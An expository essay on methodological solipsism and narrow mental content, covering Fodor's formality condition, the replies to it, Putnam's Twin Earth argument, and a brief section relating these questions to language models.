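# Methodological solipsism, narrow content and how beliefs and desires are individuated

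## What makes two beliefs the same belief

Methodological solipsism is the policy, in psychology, of classifying people's mental states without reference to anything outside those people. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued for it in a 1980 paper that Haugeland reprinted in *Mind Design*. By then Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge had published arguments that what a person believes depends partly on the person's surroundings. If they were right, a psychology that ignores the surroundings may not be about beliefs at all. The literature that followed, much of it technical, grew out of the question of when two people believe the same thing.

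The older and more natural answer is that whether two beliefs are the same depends only on facts internal to the believers. Descartes supposed that his perceptions and beliefs could have been exactly the same even if the world had been nothing like he thought. Most people who had never considered the matter would probably agree with him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content*, which is why the arguments of the 1970s were surprising.

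### Attitude and content

A propositional attitude is a mental state such as a belief, a desire or a hope, which people report with sentences like "Galileo believes that the earth moves" or "Pia hopes that it will rain". We constantly use these states to make sense of one another. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at this evening's party. Anyone who knows this will easily predict that Jay will stay away.

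Every such state has two parts, an attitude, such as believing, hoping, fearing or wanting, and a content, which is how things are according to the belief, or how they would be if the desire came true. The two vary independently. Believing that it is raining and hoping that it is raining are different attitudes to the same content, while believing that it is raining and believing that it is sunny are the same attitude to different contents. Fodor doubted that a serious psychology could do without either part, since it has to distinguish thinking that Marvin is melancholy both from thinking that Sam is and from merely pretending that Marvin is.

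Because a belief has content, it has truth conditions, which are the way the world must be for the belief to be true. Galileo's belief is true if the earth moves and false if it does not. Truth conditions depend on reference, the relation between a word or concept and the thing it stands for. The truth of Galileo's belief depends on whether the earth moves because part of the belief refers to the earth. Desires have satisfaction conditions instead, which are the way the world must become for the person to get what he or she wants. A desire can fail to match the world without being faulty.

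On the view that Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell made standard, the content of a belief is a proposition, an abstract item that has the same truth conditions whatever sentence expresses it. If Galileo said "La terra si muove" and an English speaker says "The earth moves", they express the same proposition and so believe the same thing. Philosophers disagree about what propositions are (Russell himself had decided by 1918 that "obviously propositions are nothing"), but this matters little to the dispute over whether a belief's content depends on the believer's surroundings. That dispute depends more on an assumption that usually accompanies the standard view, that beliefs with different truth conditions have different contents.

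"The same belief" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the same token or the same type. Liebesman's *Types and Tokens* illustrates the distinction with a note that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note contains four word tokens, which are particular inscriptions, but only two word types, "remember" and "homework". Similarly, if John and Mary both believe that water flows, they have two token beliefs of one type. To individuate beliefs is to settle when two tokens belong to the same type. Any two tokens are alike in some respects and different in others, so this requires deciding which respects matter.

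### Opaque and transparent reports

Oedipus wants to marry Jocasta. Jocasta, though he has no idea of it, is his mother. Does Oedipus want to marry his mother?

In one sense, Oedipus wants to marry his mother, because the woman he wants to marry is his mother. Philosophers call a report of his desire transparent when they read it this way, so that any expression referring to the same person can replace another without changing whether the report is true. In another sense, he does not want to marry his mother, and the suggestion would horrify him. Read this way, the report is opaque. It conveys how Oedipus thinks of the woman as well as which woman she is, so replacing "Jocasta" with "his mother" makes a true report false. Opaque reports can also be true when the thing described doesn't exist, as when a child believes that Santa Claus is coming, whereas a transparent report needs an actual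 object for the belief to be about.

This puzzle goes back to Frege in 1892. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports*, his solution was that a name has both a reference and a sense, which is a way of presenting the thing referred to, and that in a belief report the sense is what counts.

Fodor distinguished two rules for sorting belief tokens into types, not two kinds of belief. The transparent rule counts the belief that the Morning Star rises in the east and the belief that the Evening Star rises in the east as one belief, because both names refer to Venus. The opaque rule counts them as two. Fodor thought the opaque rule was nearly always the one we want for explaining what people do. Oedipus courts the woman while he thinks of her as Jocasta, but his behaviour changes drastically once he thinks of her as his mother, even though she is the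 same woman throughout.

Oedipus thinks of one person in two ways. In the cases that started the dispute about surroundings, people think of two different things in the same way. Fodor's own example was a pair of lakes, both named "Lake Erie", one in North America and one somewhere else. A person near each lake thinks "Lake Erie is wet". Fodor was inclined to say that these thoughts differ in content because they are about different lakes, but he admitted to feeling some pull toward calling them the same. He found a similar difficulty when two people each think "I'm ill". One of them may be right and the other wrong, which is hard to explain if they share a single belief. Yet both behave alike, and it is natural to suppose that they do so for the same reason. He recommended keeping both ways of sorting thoughts and being clear about which is in use.

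### The question about duplicates

Philosophers usually sharpen the issue by asking whether twins must have all the same attitudes. In this literature, twins are two thinkers who are exact internal duplicates but live in different surroundings. The most famous pair live on Earth and on Putnam's Twin Earth, where the lakes hold a liquid that merely resembles water.

Knowledge plainly depends on the thinker's surroundings, because nobody can know that it is raining unless it is. So does the truth of a thought that involves "here" or "now". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind, philosophy of* (1998) gives the example of someone in Maryland and someone in Canberra who both think that it is hot here. Transparently reported beliefs also depend on the surroundings, more or less by definition. Philosophers disagree about whether the same is true of ordinary beliefs, desires and intentions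 under opaque reports, such as the belief that water quenches thirst. Internalism is the view that twins share all their attitudes, or at least all that psychology needs. Externalism is the view that at least some attitudes essentially have wide content, which depends partly on the thinker's surroundings or history.

Philosophers make "depends only on internal states" precise with the notion of supervenience. One set of properties supervenes on another when two things cannot differ in the first without also differing in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates this with a perfect forger, who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule of pigment. Her copy must have the same arrangement of colours and shapes as the original, so those features supervene on the physical make-up of the canvas. Being painted by El Greco does not, and neither does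 the painting's price at auction. Internalists think that believing water is wet is like the arrangement of colours, while externalists think it is more like being a genuine El Greco.

As a formula, the internalist's claim about attitudes is that, for any thinkers x and y and any possible worlds w₁ and w₂,

**Int(x, w₁) = Int(y, w₂) → Att(x, w₁) = Att(y, w₂)**

Here Int(x, w₁) stands for all the internal properties that x has in world w₁, Att(x, w₁) stands for all of x's attitudes there, and a possible world is a complete way that things might have been. The formula uses two worlds so that it also covers comparisons between an actual person and that person as she would have been had she grown up somewhere else. It doesn't imply that internal duplicates exist, but it rules out any possible pair who match internally and differ in their attitudes. A single coherent example of such a pair would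 refute it, which is why so much of the argument relies on thought experiments.

An internalist can accept that the world causes our beliefs. Radiation may cause a cancer, but the cancer is still an internal condition of the body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* gives a mosquito bite as a contrasting example. A surgeon could produce a mark identical to a bite, molecule for molecule, but it would not be a mosquito bite because no mosquito bit anyone. Externalists hold that some beliefs are like the bite, because their relations to things outside the person are part of what makes them the beliefs they are. This view does not require anything nonphysical, since those outside things may be as physical as the brain. Even if beliefs supervene on the brain, two people with quite different brains may share a belief.

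The boundary between internal and external properties is not entirely clear. Most participants in the debate count physical properties of the body and brain as internal if they do not depend on anything outside the body and brain. Katalin Farkas pointed out in 2003 that this definition leaves no room for an internalist who thinks that the mind is not physical, which is a problem because Descartes, the usual model of an internalist, held that view. One repair is to require that twins also match in any non-physical internal properties. Such repairs have not settled the basic disagreement between internalists and externalists. In a 2009 PhilPapers survey, 51.1 per cent of analytic philosophers accepted or leaned towards externalism, 20 per cent favoured internalism, and the rest gave some other answer.

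### Why it mattered in the 1980s

For much of the early twentieth century, many philosophers held that citing someone's belief and desire makes sense of an action without identifying its cause. Donald Davidson did the most to overturn that view, and by the 1980s philosophers commonly held that beliefs and desires cause behaviour. If a belief causes behaviour, it presumably has to be something in the person that is active when the person acts.

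Philosophers disputed how literally to take this. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes two opposing attitudes. On the first, whether someone has a certain belief is like whether he has a certain virus, which is an internal matter of fact even when an observer has to guess. On the second, it is like whether he has style, where a sensible answer begins "well, it all depends on what you're interested in".

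Fodor took the first attitude. In *Psychosemantics* (1987) he defended intentional realism, the view that beliefs and desires are, as Dennett put it in his *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics* (1988), "real, causally involved, determinately contentful states". Philosophers usually call the alternative instrumentalism. An instrumentalist treats ascribing beliefs as a useful way of predicting behaviour and makes no further claim about what is in the head. Dennett gave the classic example in *Intentional Systems* (1971), where a person plays against a chess computer too complicated for anyone to predict from its circuits or its program. The player's best hope is to assume that the machine has certain information and goals, work out the most rational move given these, and expect that move. Dennett thought the worry about whether the computer really has beliefs was misplaced, because the predictions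 are the same whatever one calls the things one ascribes.

Dennett did not accept that he had to choose a side. By 1981 he maintained that belief is a perfectly objective phenomenon, but that an observer can discern it only by adopting this predictive strategy and seeing how well it works. He was also willing to see Fodor's bolder theory pursued. In the 1988 review he observed that biologists had learned a great deal by treating Mendel's genes as real, discrete items, even if the molecular details later proved messier. He thought a psychologist could likewise start out as a realist about beliefs and fall back on instrumentalism if necessary.

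Externalism is a problem chiefly for realists, who hold that people act as they do because of the contents of their beliefs. Suppose that twins each want a drink and reach for a glass. The same nerves fire and the same muscles contract. If the twins nevertheless differ in what they believe, the difference lies in their surroundings and seems to have contributed nothing to the movement of either arm. The realist must then explain how content can cause action from inside the head when something outside the head partly fixes it. Dennett thought that a realist who wanted to respect both the brain's causal role and the reference of thoughts could only do so by distinguishing wide content from narrow content, the kind that twins are bound to share.

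An instrumentalist does not need any particular item inside the agent to carry a belief's content by itself. In Dennett's predictive strategy, the observer works out what an agent ought to believe "given its place in the world and its purpose", and so takes the agent's surroundings into account from the first step. The realist will object that this leaves unexplained why the strategy works so well.

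### Language models

Similar questions arise for a language model, a computer program that estimates how likely each possible next token is in a stretch of text (a token here is a word or a piece of one, unrelated to Liebesman's distinction). Its developers run the program over a training corpus, a vast body of text written mostly by people, and repeatedly adjust its weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. The weights are the billions of stored numbers that determine how the program turns input into output. Developers then train the model further on sample conversations, people's judgements of its answers and tasks whose results a computer can check, so that it answers questions and carries out instructions. To produce text, the program selects a token, adds it to the text so far and repeats the process. The weights normally stay fixed during this process,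 but each new input produces its own activations, the temporary numbers that the program computes on the way to its output. Anyone who has the weights can make an exact copy of the model, so the internal duplicates that philosophers of mind have had to imagine are routine for language models.

Fodor held that psychology should individuate mental states under a formality condition, which says that mental processes respond only to the form of representations, not to their truth or reference. Putnam and Burge argued that content depends on the physical world and on the thinker's linguistic community. Narrow content was an attempt to preserve part of each view. Dennett proposed describing a thinker's internal states by the imagined world they would fit, and Stich proposed doing psychology without content. If a language model has beliefs, they might be fixed by its internal states, by the actual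 world whose people and things shaped its training text, or by the world as it would be if that text were true.

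## Fodor's methodological solipsism

Fodor (1980), in *Methodological solipsism considered as a research strategy in cognitive psychology*, argued that cognitive psychologists were already ignoring their subjects' surroundings, often without realising it, and that they were right to do so. Behavioral and Brain Sciences published the paper and invited replies, and its *BBS volume 3 issue 1 cover and front matter* (1980) lists 25 commentaries. Fodor remarked in his response that his critics disagreed with one another about as much as with him.

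Fodor took the phrase "methodological solipsism" from Putnam, who used it for the rule that psychologists should use only narrow psychological states. Putnam called a state narrow if ascribing it to someone does not presuppose that any other individual exists, and wide if it does. One person's jealousy of another is a wide state. Putnam thought that three centuries of failure by psychologists who followed the rule were strong evidence against it. Fodor replied that the failures would presumably have to include Locke, Kant, Freud and Chomsky, and that he would be glad to fail as they had.

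### Two theories of mind

Fodor started from the representational theory of mind, which he thought most cognitive psychologists held. On this theory, to believe that Marvin is melancholy is to stand in a certain relation to a mental representation whose content is that Marvin is melancholy. Someone who hopes that Marvin is melancholy stands in a different relation to a representation with the same content. The relation thus explains which kind of propositional attitude a person has, and the representation explains its content.

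The computational theory of mind adds that mental processes, such as drawing an inference, operate on representations only because of their form. For example, a program could take any sentence made by joining two others with "and" and print the first of the two. It would never go from a true sentence to a false one, although it only looks for the word "and" and doesn't respond to what the sentences mean. Fodor hoped that the whole mind worked like this, because it would explain how thoughts with sensible contents can have sensible effects in a physical brain.

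The formality condition requires that mental processes respond only to the form of representations. Fodor explained form negatively, as whatever one can specify about representations without mentioning semantic properties such as truth, reference and meaning. Since he had no complete list of semantic properties, he admitted that the notion would have to remain "intuitive and metaphoric". Roughly, a formal operation responds to the shapes of representations. It need not respond to grammar, since rotating a mental image would also be a formal operation even though images have no obvious grammar.

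Vague as it is, the condition has a definite consequence for how psychologists may individuate thoughts. If s is a thinker, R is a relation such as believing, and m₁ and m₂ are two mental representations, then

**R(s, m₁) and R(s, m₂) are states of different types only if form(m₁) ≠ form(m₂)**

Peter's thought that Sam is silly differs in content from his thought that Sally is depressed. According to the computational theory, the two thoughts can differ in content only if their representations also differ in form. If form depends only on what is inside the thinker, internally identical twins have representations with the same form, so a psychology that obeys Fodor's formality condition has no basis for distinguishing the twins' thoughts.

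The condition also excludes some familiar mental states from psychology. Knowledge involves truth, which is a semantic property, so Fodor concluded that there could be a psychology of belief but not of knowledge. He ruled out a psychology of seeing by similar reasoning, which he credited to Gilbert Ryle, because one cannot see a dagger that isn't there.

Fodor thought that this was the real issue in a much older dispute. Rational psychologists, as he called those in Descartes's tradition, would say that Macbeth is in the same mental state when he hallucinates a dagger as he would be if the dagger were real. Naturalists, among whom Fodor included William James, John Dewey and the psychologist J. J. Gibson, held that psychology is a branch of biology and that psychologists should classify an organism's states by how it interacts with its environment. The dispute had also come to involve questions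 about introspection and behaviourism. Descartes may have relied on the idea that we can tell by introspection which mental states are the same, and many naturalists were behaviourists who wanted to do without mental representations altogether. Fodor wanted to argue about the formality condition without committing himself to either view.

### The oracles, the blocks and the baseball program

To connect the formality condition with Descartes, Fodor compared the mind to a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. The tape corresponds to working memory. Fodor added "oracles" to let in information about the environment. These correspond to the senses and write on the tape in response to energy from outside.

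The environment can then affect the machine's computations only through the symbols that the oracles write. If someone disconnected the oracles and Descartes's deceiving demon typed the same symbols, the machine would go through exactly the same steps. Whether the symbols are true, or represent anything at all, makes no difference to what it does next. This is the step from the formality condition to methodological solipsism. If mental processes are like the machine's, a psychologist can describe them without mentioning anything beyond the oracles.

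Fodor then pointed to a real program, written by Terry Winograd, that seemed to live in a simple world of geometric blocks. It could arrange the blocks on command, report their present and past positions, make simple plans and discuss what it was doing in something close to English. There were no blocks, but Winograd had arranged the machine's memory to hold whatever data it would have held if there had been blocks to perceive and move. Fodor described it as "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot" and concluded that "the machine lives in an entirely notional world; all its beliefs are false." This did not affect its operation, because falsity is a semantic property and the machine had access only to formal ones.

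His other example was a machine that answers questions about baseball. When asked which National League pitcher had the most wins since Dizzy Dean, it types that Robin Roberts won 28. Fodor said that anyone who thinks the machine has referred to Robin Roberts is deluded. The programmer may interpret the output as a statement about Roberts, but the machine has no access to that interpretation and would compute in the same way without it. Fodor concluded that researchers could not discover what symbols were about as long as they studied mental processes as formal operations on those symbols, even if they advertised their simulations as work on how thought or language relates to the world.

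These two examples are not fully consistent. A belief must have content to be false, so when Fodor calls the blocks program's beliefs false, he seems to grant that they are about blocks. Yet he denies that the baseball program's output is about anything, except as the programmer interprets it. If the same applies to the blocks program, its "beliefs" are neither true nor false. The formality condition doesn't settle which description is correct, because it concerns only the properties that a program's operations respond to.

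### Why explanations of behaviour are opaque

Some programs work this way, but Fodor needed a further argument to show that psychologists should study people this way. He relied on the distinction between opaque reports, which capture how a person thinks of something, and transparent reports, which capture only which thing the person is thinking of.

Suppose that John wants to meet the girl next door. If this is true opaquely, we can make some reasonable guesses about what he will do. He is likely to call on his neighbour, or to say that he wants to meet the girl next door. If we know only that it is true transparently, we can predict very little. John may believe that the girl he wants to meet "languishes in Latvia", in which case he won't knock on the neighbour's door. The transparent report gives us more information about the world, since it implies that there is such a girl, but less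 about the causes of John's behaviour. On the representational theory, this is because John acts on the representation he has in mind, and only the opaque report identifies that representation.

Fodor needed this to support the formality condition, and he argued in two steps. First, transparent sorting is plainly incompatible with the condition. To count a belief about the Morning Star and a belief about the Evening Star as one belief, a psychologist has to use the fact that both names refer to Venus, and no plausible system of mental representations would give every pair of names for the same thing the same form. Second, opaque sorting may be compatible with the condition. If beliefs that differ in content always involve representations that differ in form, the two beliefs about Venus can lead to different behaviour because of that difference in form. Fodor presented this second step as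 speculation, attractive mainly because he could not see how internal representations could differ in their causal role unless they differed in form.

Fodor also limited the behaviour his theory had to explain. When Elizabeth Bennet is rude to Darcy in *Pride and Prejudice*, she is insulting the man she will eventually marry. A theory of what caused her behaviour might explain why she was rude to him, but could hardly explain why she insulted her future husband, even though these are the same act. Fodor was betting that behaviour is systematic under some of the descriptions that the agent has in mind. Someone who wants psychology to explain how people deal with particular things around them will find this restriction harder to accept, and much of the later dispute was about it.

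### Sam, Misha and the two taxonomies

Fodor wanted to say that two people have the same belief, opaquely sorted, whenever they stand in the same relation to representations of the same form. He admitted that this is not quite right, because of thoughts like "I'm ill". When Sam and Misha each think this, the same words run through their heads, but their thoughts have different truth conditions. We would not ordinarily say that they believe the same thing, even on an opaque reading.

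Fodor considered whether a hidden difference in the thinkers' heads might distinguish thoughts like these. In his example, Misha thinks of Sam "he feels faint" while Alfred thinks of Misha "he feels faint". If someone asked them whom they meant, Misha would say Sam and Alfred would say Misha, so perhaps these dispositions are part of their thoughts. Fodor replied that if we count every difference of this kind, hardly any two people will ever share a thought. The proposal also can't deal with "I'm ill", because even if everything in Sam's head were exactly like everything in Misha's, each would be thinking about himself.

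We also sometimes count thoughts as the same even though they differ in form. If I think "I'm sick" and you think of me "he's sick", we both believe that I am sick. Ordinary opaque sorting therefore takes some account of reference, and Fodor called it "semi-transparent". He used "fully opaque" for a stricter way of sorting that ignores reference altogether, under which Sam and Misha have the same belief.

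| Pair of thoughts | Transparent | Ordinary opaque | Fully opaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Morning Star rises in the east" and "The Evening Star rises in the east" | same | different | different |
| I think "I'm sick"; you think of me "he's sick" | same | same | different |
| Sam thinks "I'm ill"; Misha thinks "I'm ill" | different | different | same |

Fodor thought psychologists probably needed both the ordinary and the fully opaque taxonomy. The fully opaque one allows Sam and Misha to share a belief that is true in Sam's case and false in Misha's, while the ordinary one leaves them without a shared reason for going to bed. He thought our ordinary notion of belief includes the idea that a difference in belief should, other things being equal, show up somewhere in behaviour, but the difference between Sam and Misha might not show up even in principle.

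Fodor recommended two taxonomies but used the fully opaque one for the rest of the paper. He equated it with Putnam's narrow states, since both allow beliefs of the same type to have different truth conditions. But if beliefs with different truth conditions have different contents, as is usually assumed, then what Sam and Misha share is not a content, and it isn't obvious what else it could be. Fodor left this open in 1980, and Stich later concluded that psychology should do without content.

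### Whether mental processes could respond to truth

Fodor suspected that denying the formality condition was a conceptual mistake as well as bad research policy. But he rejected the traditional argument that the mind would have to compare a belief with the world to find out whether it is true, and can only compare it with other representations of the world. Fodor thought that this argument confuses what truth is with how we find out about it. A belief may be true because it corresponds to the world, even though we check it only by seeing how well it fits our other beliefs.

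Fodor's own argument compared two rules, such as taking an umbrella if it is raining and taking an umbrella if you believe that it is raining. His example used letters rather than an umbrella. If someone wrongly believes that it is raining, the second rule requires her to take the umbrella and the first does not. But she could only try to follow them in the same way, because once she has done all she can to establish whether it is raining, she has also done all she can to decide whether to believe it. Fodor likened a rule that required her to respond to the rain whatever she believed to the advice "buy low, sell high". Since a mental process cannot respond to a belief's truth over and above the fact that the thinker holds it, the formality condition seems to follow.

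Fodor called this argument only a sketch, and it is incomplete. It concerns what a mental process can respond to, but his dispute with naturalists is about how psychologists should classify mental states. A naturalist can agree that nothing in Macbeth's head responds to whether the dagger is real and still think that seeing and hallucinating are different states. Similarly, a dermatologist can distinguish a mosquito bite from a perfect surgical copy, even though the skin reacts to both in the same way. Fodor also needs the premise that psychologists should classify states only by differences that could affect behaviour. That premise has to come from his earlier argument about John and Oedipus, which concerns the part of psychology that explains how mental states cause behaviour. Fodor claimed that the formality condition was warranted at least in that part of psychology.

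In *States' rights*, Block and Bromberger instead accused Fodor of blurring the distinction between representations and the states that contain them. Believing that Marvin is melancholy and hoping that he is involve the same representation but lead to different behaviour, so the processes that produce behaviour must operate on whole states. Even a Turing machine's next step depends on its current state as well as on the symbol it is scanning. Fodor agreed that he had "played fast and loose" here. He said that, strictly, mental operations apply to states, but they do so in virtue of the form of the representations involved.

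Block and Bromberger thought that the correction raised a problem for Fodor's claim that thoughts with different contents must differ in form. Suppose that we think in an inner language that, like English, has one form, "bank", for both riverbanks and financial institutions. The mind might apply one set of procedures to "bank" when the topic is cheques and another when the topic is fishing. The same form would then have different causal roles, which Fodor had found hard to imagine. They predicted that Fodor would answer that the inner language really has two forms, as if "bank" carried one invisible subscript in conversations about money and another in conversations about rivers. But they said that his claim becomes nearly trivial if any internal difference that affects a representation's causal role counts as a difference in form.

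Fodor gave the answer they had predicted and cheerfully described it as gerrymandering. He said that scientists always individuate the things their theories postulate in whatever way the theories require, and that the formality condition had never been a rule for counting representations. It required only that psychologists specify them without semantic terms. This saves the condition by weakening it. Fodor can no longer constrain psychology in advance with the claim that every difference in content comes with a difference in form. The claim becomes a prediction that psychologists will find it useful to divide up forms that way.

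They also asked why there should be no psychology of arithmetic, since knowing that 7 + 5 = 12 does not seem to involve the environment. Fodor replied that a process may respond to a semantic property by way of a formal one when the two always go together. In elementary logic, for instance, formal rules let one derive from given premises exactly the conclusions that follow from them. This reply would also cover simple sums, which a mechanical procedure can check, but not arithmetic as a whole, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent formal system of the usual kind yields all the truths of arithmetic. Fodor added only that the problem was very hard.

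Finally, Block and Bromberger asked why Fodor had put meaning on his list of forbidden properties, given that his arguments concerned only truth and reference. Perhaps mental processes could respond to some aspects of meaning. Fodor said he had known this would get him into trouble. He hoped to replace meaning with the inferences a representation takes part in and its truth or reference, but conceded that he had no argument that this could work.

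Maloney (1985), in *Methodological solipsism reconsidered as a research strategy in cognitive psychology*, objected that computational psychologists cannot avoid semantics even when they are only identifying thoughts. According to the computational theory, a thought's identity depends on its computational relations to other thoughts. Maloney argued that semantics is fundamental in determining an important subset of those relations. If he was right, computational psychologists depend on semantics as much as naturalists do, and their approach is no better as a research strategy.

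Fodor's earlier reply about "bank" suggests an answer to this. Psychologists may use any evidence to work out which forms to postulate, including evidence about what people are thinking of, provided that the finished theory contains no semantic terms. Similarly, we might need to know that the symbols in an accountant's program stand for sums of money to work out what the program does, yet still be able to write down all its rules without mentioning money. The answer succeeds only if psychologists can do the same for thoughts, and Fodor's 1980 argument that they could relied largely on the promise of the research.

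### The case against a naturalistic psychology

None of this counts against having a naturalistic psychology as well. Fodor accepted that when he thinks about Robin Roberts, he really is thinking about Roberts, presumably because of some causal connection between them. He thought that, in principle, computational psychologists should describe the formal processes and naturalists should discover what connects representations with the things they represent. But he also thought that computational psychology was the only psychology we were likely to get.

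Fodor's first argument used Putnam's example of a distant planet where the stuff people call "water" differs chemically from ours. If Putnam was right that the inhabitants' thoughts are not about water, then what a thought is about depends on chemistry. A naturalist who wants to say how our thoughts are connected with water must first say what water is, and only a chemist can tell her. Since people can think about anything, a naturalistic psychology of thought would have to wait for all of science. Fodor wrote that the naturalists "will inherit the Earth, but only after everybody else is finished with it." The linguist Leonard Bloomfield had made a similar complaint about semantics in 1933. He said that we can define "salt" accurately because chemists have told us that salt is sodium chloride, but we have no comparable way of defining words like "love" and "hate".

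Some readers will deny that Putnam's example shows this. They may say that the other planet has a second kind of water. Fodor therefore gave another version of the argument, which he meant to work whatever one thinks of the example.

1. A naturalistic psychology would consist of scientific laws relating thoughts to the things they are about.
2. To state such a law, one needs a description of those things under which laws apply to them.
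3. Everyday descriptions will rarely do. "What Granny likes with her herring" describes salt, but no law concerns salt under that description, and Fodor doubted that even "salt" would serve. "NaCl" would.
4. We get descriptions such as "NaCl" only from the other sciences, and for most of the things we think about we do not yet have them.

On this view, the naturalist must do more than say that "salt" refers to whatever it refers to, because that doesn't explain what the causal connection with salt might be. Following Hartry Field, Fodor acknowledged that it may be enough for someone working out how the truth of sentences depends on the reference of words. Fodor thought that behaviourists had faced the same problem. They demanded a physical description of each stimulus, but in practice they ignored the demand and called a pencil a pencil. He asked whether anyone expected physicists to supply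 a useful description of pencils within the next three hundred years.

A psychologist who accepts the formality condition avoids the problem. To explain why someone gets up early to look for the Morning Star, she needs to know that the person thinks of the planet as "the Morning Star", but she doesn't need to know what the planet is made of.

The argument proves less than Fodor suggested. Chemists have already told us what water and salt are, so the naturalist no longer has to wait for a science of his own leading examples. Pencils are harder, since they have little in common physically that other objects lack, and more physics may not help. If so, the obstacle is that there may be no laws about pencils, however long the naturalist waits. Fodor's heavy reliance on physical descriptions is also odd, because Fodor (1974) had denied that psychological theories must reduce to physical ones. If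 psychologists may use their own vocabulary for mental states, a naturalist can ask why they may not use their own vocabulary for the environment too, so long as they find reliable generalisations in it.

Sober (1982), in *Rational versus naturalistic biology*, replied that Fodor's reasoning would also make a naturalistic biology impossible. Biologists constantly classify organisms by their relations to an environment that other scientists have not finished describing. When they call a moth well camouflaged, for example, they are describing its relation to the bark it rests on and the birds that hunt it. They did not need a complete physics of bark to study camouflage. Fodor could answer that biologists have found descriptions of the environment that support generalisations, such as "predator", and that psychologists have not. That may be true, but psychologists' lack of progress so far is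 no reason to think that they must wait until the other sciences are complete.

In his 1980 commentary, Andrew Woodfield described a way of classifying states that falls between the two camps. A psychologist might group different patterns of retinal stimulation together because they are of a kind that human faces normally cause. A person can receive such stimulation when no face is present, so this classification is consistent with the mild form of the solipsist's rule. But stimulation of that kind could not exist in a world without faces. Woodfield also asked where the thinker stops and the surroundings begin. Someone could want to wave even if, unknown to him, he had no hands, and could presumably have the same visual experiences without eyes. If psychologists leave out the environment because mental states could exist without it, they have the same reason to leave out most of the body.

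Other commentators were less troubled by losing naturalistic psychology than Fodor seemed to be. Eugene Charniak, a computer scientist, argued that a theory of how thoughts connect with the world could add no predictions to those of the formal theory. He imagined a computer with a television camera that learns to recognise pencils. If the camera were replaced with a device that sent the same signals when nothing was there, the machine would behave no differently. Charniak proposed that an object really was a pencil if at least four out of five consumers thought so. This test needs no physics, and a naturalist might want to borrow it. Fodor objected that it was "seriously underdescribed".

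Fodor claimed that truth and reference "aren't psychological categories", but he did not conclude that thoughts lack reference, or that we might all be in the position of Winograd's program. He had no doubt that some relation between himself and Roberts let him think about Roberts, and he said that he knew how many games Roberts had won.

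## Putnam's Twin Earth and the dependence of meaning on the physical world

Putnam introduced Twin Earth in a 1975 essay on the meaning of words. Philosophers had long assumed that knowing what a word means is being in a certain psychological state, and that a word's meaning determines what it refers to. Putnam argued that these assumptions cannot both be true, because what some words refer to depends on the world around the people who use them.

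### The two assumptions

The extension of a word is the set of things it is true of, so the extension of "rabbit" is the set of rabbits. Terms with different meanings can have the same extension. If every creature with a heart also has a kidney, and vice versa, then "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are true of the same animals. Philosophers had assumed that terms with the same meaning cannot have different extensions, but Putnam remarked that nobody had ever argued for this.

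Philosophers had assumed that the psychological state involved in knowing a meaning is narrow in Putnam's sense, presupposing nothing outside the person who is in it. Descartes and others went further and assumed that a mind without a body could be in such a state. A psychologist who allowed only narrow states would have to replace ordinary jealousy with a kind that one could also feel towards a hallucination. Putnam saw no point in this unless narrow states interact with one another regularly enough to yield psychological laws.

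His argument runs as follows.

1. Knowing the meaning of a word is a matter of being in a certain narrow psychological state.
2. The meaning of a word determines its extension.
3. So two speakers in exactly the same narrow state must use the word with the same extension.
4. But two speakers could be in exactly the same narrow state and use "water" with different extensions.
5. So the assumptions in 1 and 2 are not both true.

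If N(x) is speaker x's total narrow state and E(x) is the extension of "water" as x uses it, the two assumptions together imply

**N(x) = N(y) → E(x) = E(y)**

and a single possible pair of speakers who match in N and differ in E would refute them.

### Water in 1750

Twin Earth is almost exactly like Earth, and some of its inhabitants speak English. But the liquid in its rivers and lakes has a long chemical formula, which Putnam abbreviated to XYZ, instead of H₂O. At normal temperatures and pressures, XYZ looks and tastes the same as water, and it quenches thirst just as well.

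Putnam set the story in about 1750, when nobody on either planet knew the chemistry of what they called "water". Oscar₁ lives on Earth and Oscar₂ on Twin Earth, and they are exact duplicates in appearance, feelings and interior monologue. Yet Oscar₁ refers to H₂O when he says "water" and Oscar₂ refers to XYZ, so they are the pair that premise 4 requires.

Putnam argued that the word "water" already excluded XYZ in 1750, before chemists could tell XYZ from water, although one might think the word then covered any clear, drinkable liquid of the right sort. He considered how someone might teach the word by pointing to a glass and saying "this is water". The teacher means that something is water if it is the same liquid as what is in the glass. She also assumes that the glass contains what people around her normally call water, and she would take the lesson back if it turned out to be gin. Finding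 out whether two samples are the same liquid may take a great deal of science, so a speaker in 1750 could have called XYZ "water" and been wrong. Similarly, Putnam thought that a metal Archimedes could not distinguish from gold might still not have been gold in Archimedes' own sense of the word. If someone had shown Archimedes that it behaved differently from his other samples when melted, he would have begun to doubt that it was gold.

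Putnam also asked what "water" refers to when we talk about other possible worlds, and compared two answers:

**(a) For every world W and every x in W: x is water ↔ x is the same liquid as the stuff called "this" in W**

**(b) For every world W and every x in W: x is water ↔ x is the same liquid as the stuff called "this" in the actual world**

According to (a), XYZ would be water in a world where the teacher's glass contained XYZ. Putnam accepted (b), on which a liquid in any world is water only if it is the same liquid as the actual sample. Saul Kripke, who had reached a similar view independently, called such terms rigid. Given that water is H₂O, it could not have been anything else, even though people can imagine finding evidence that it is not H₂O.

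The argument leaves open which of the two assumptions to give up. One could say that "water" means the same on both planets but has a different extension on each, as "I" does when different people use it. Putnam instead said that the meanings differ, and so gave up the assumption that knowing a meaning is being in a narrow state.

### Elms, beeches and experts

Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech and had exactly the same concept of both. Even so, his word "elm" referred to elms and not to beeches. If the two words were switched on Twin Earth, his duplicate there would use "elm" to refer to beeches, even though nothing in their heads differed. Putnam concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head."

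Putnam argued that the use of some words depends on what he called the division of linguistic labour. Many people wear gold rings and some sell them, but only a few know how to test whether a ring is gold. The rest can use the word "gold" because they can rely on those few. Putnam compared such words to a steamship, which takes a crew to operate, and thought it a mistake to picture all words as tools like hammers, which one person can use alone. He conjectured that every linguistic community has at least some words of this kind.

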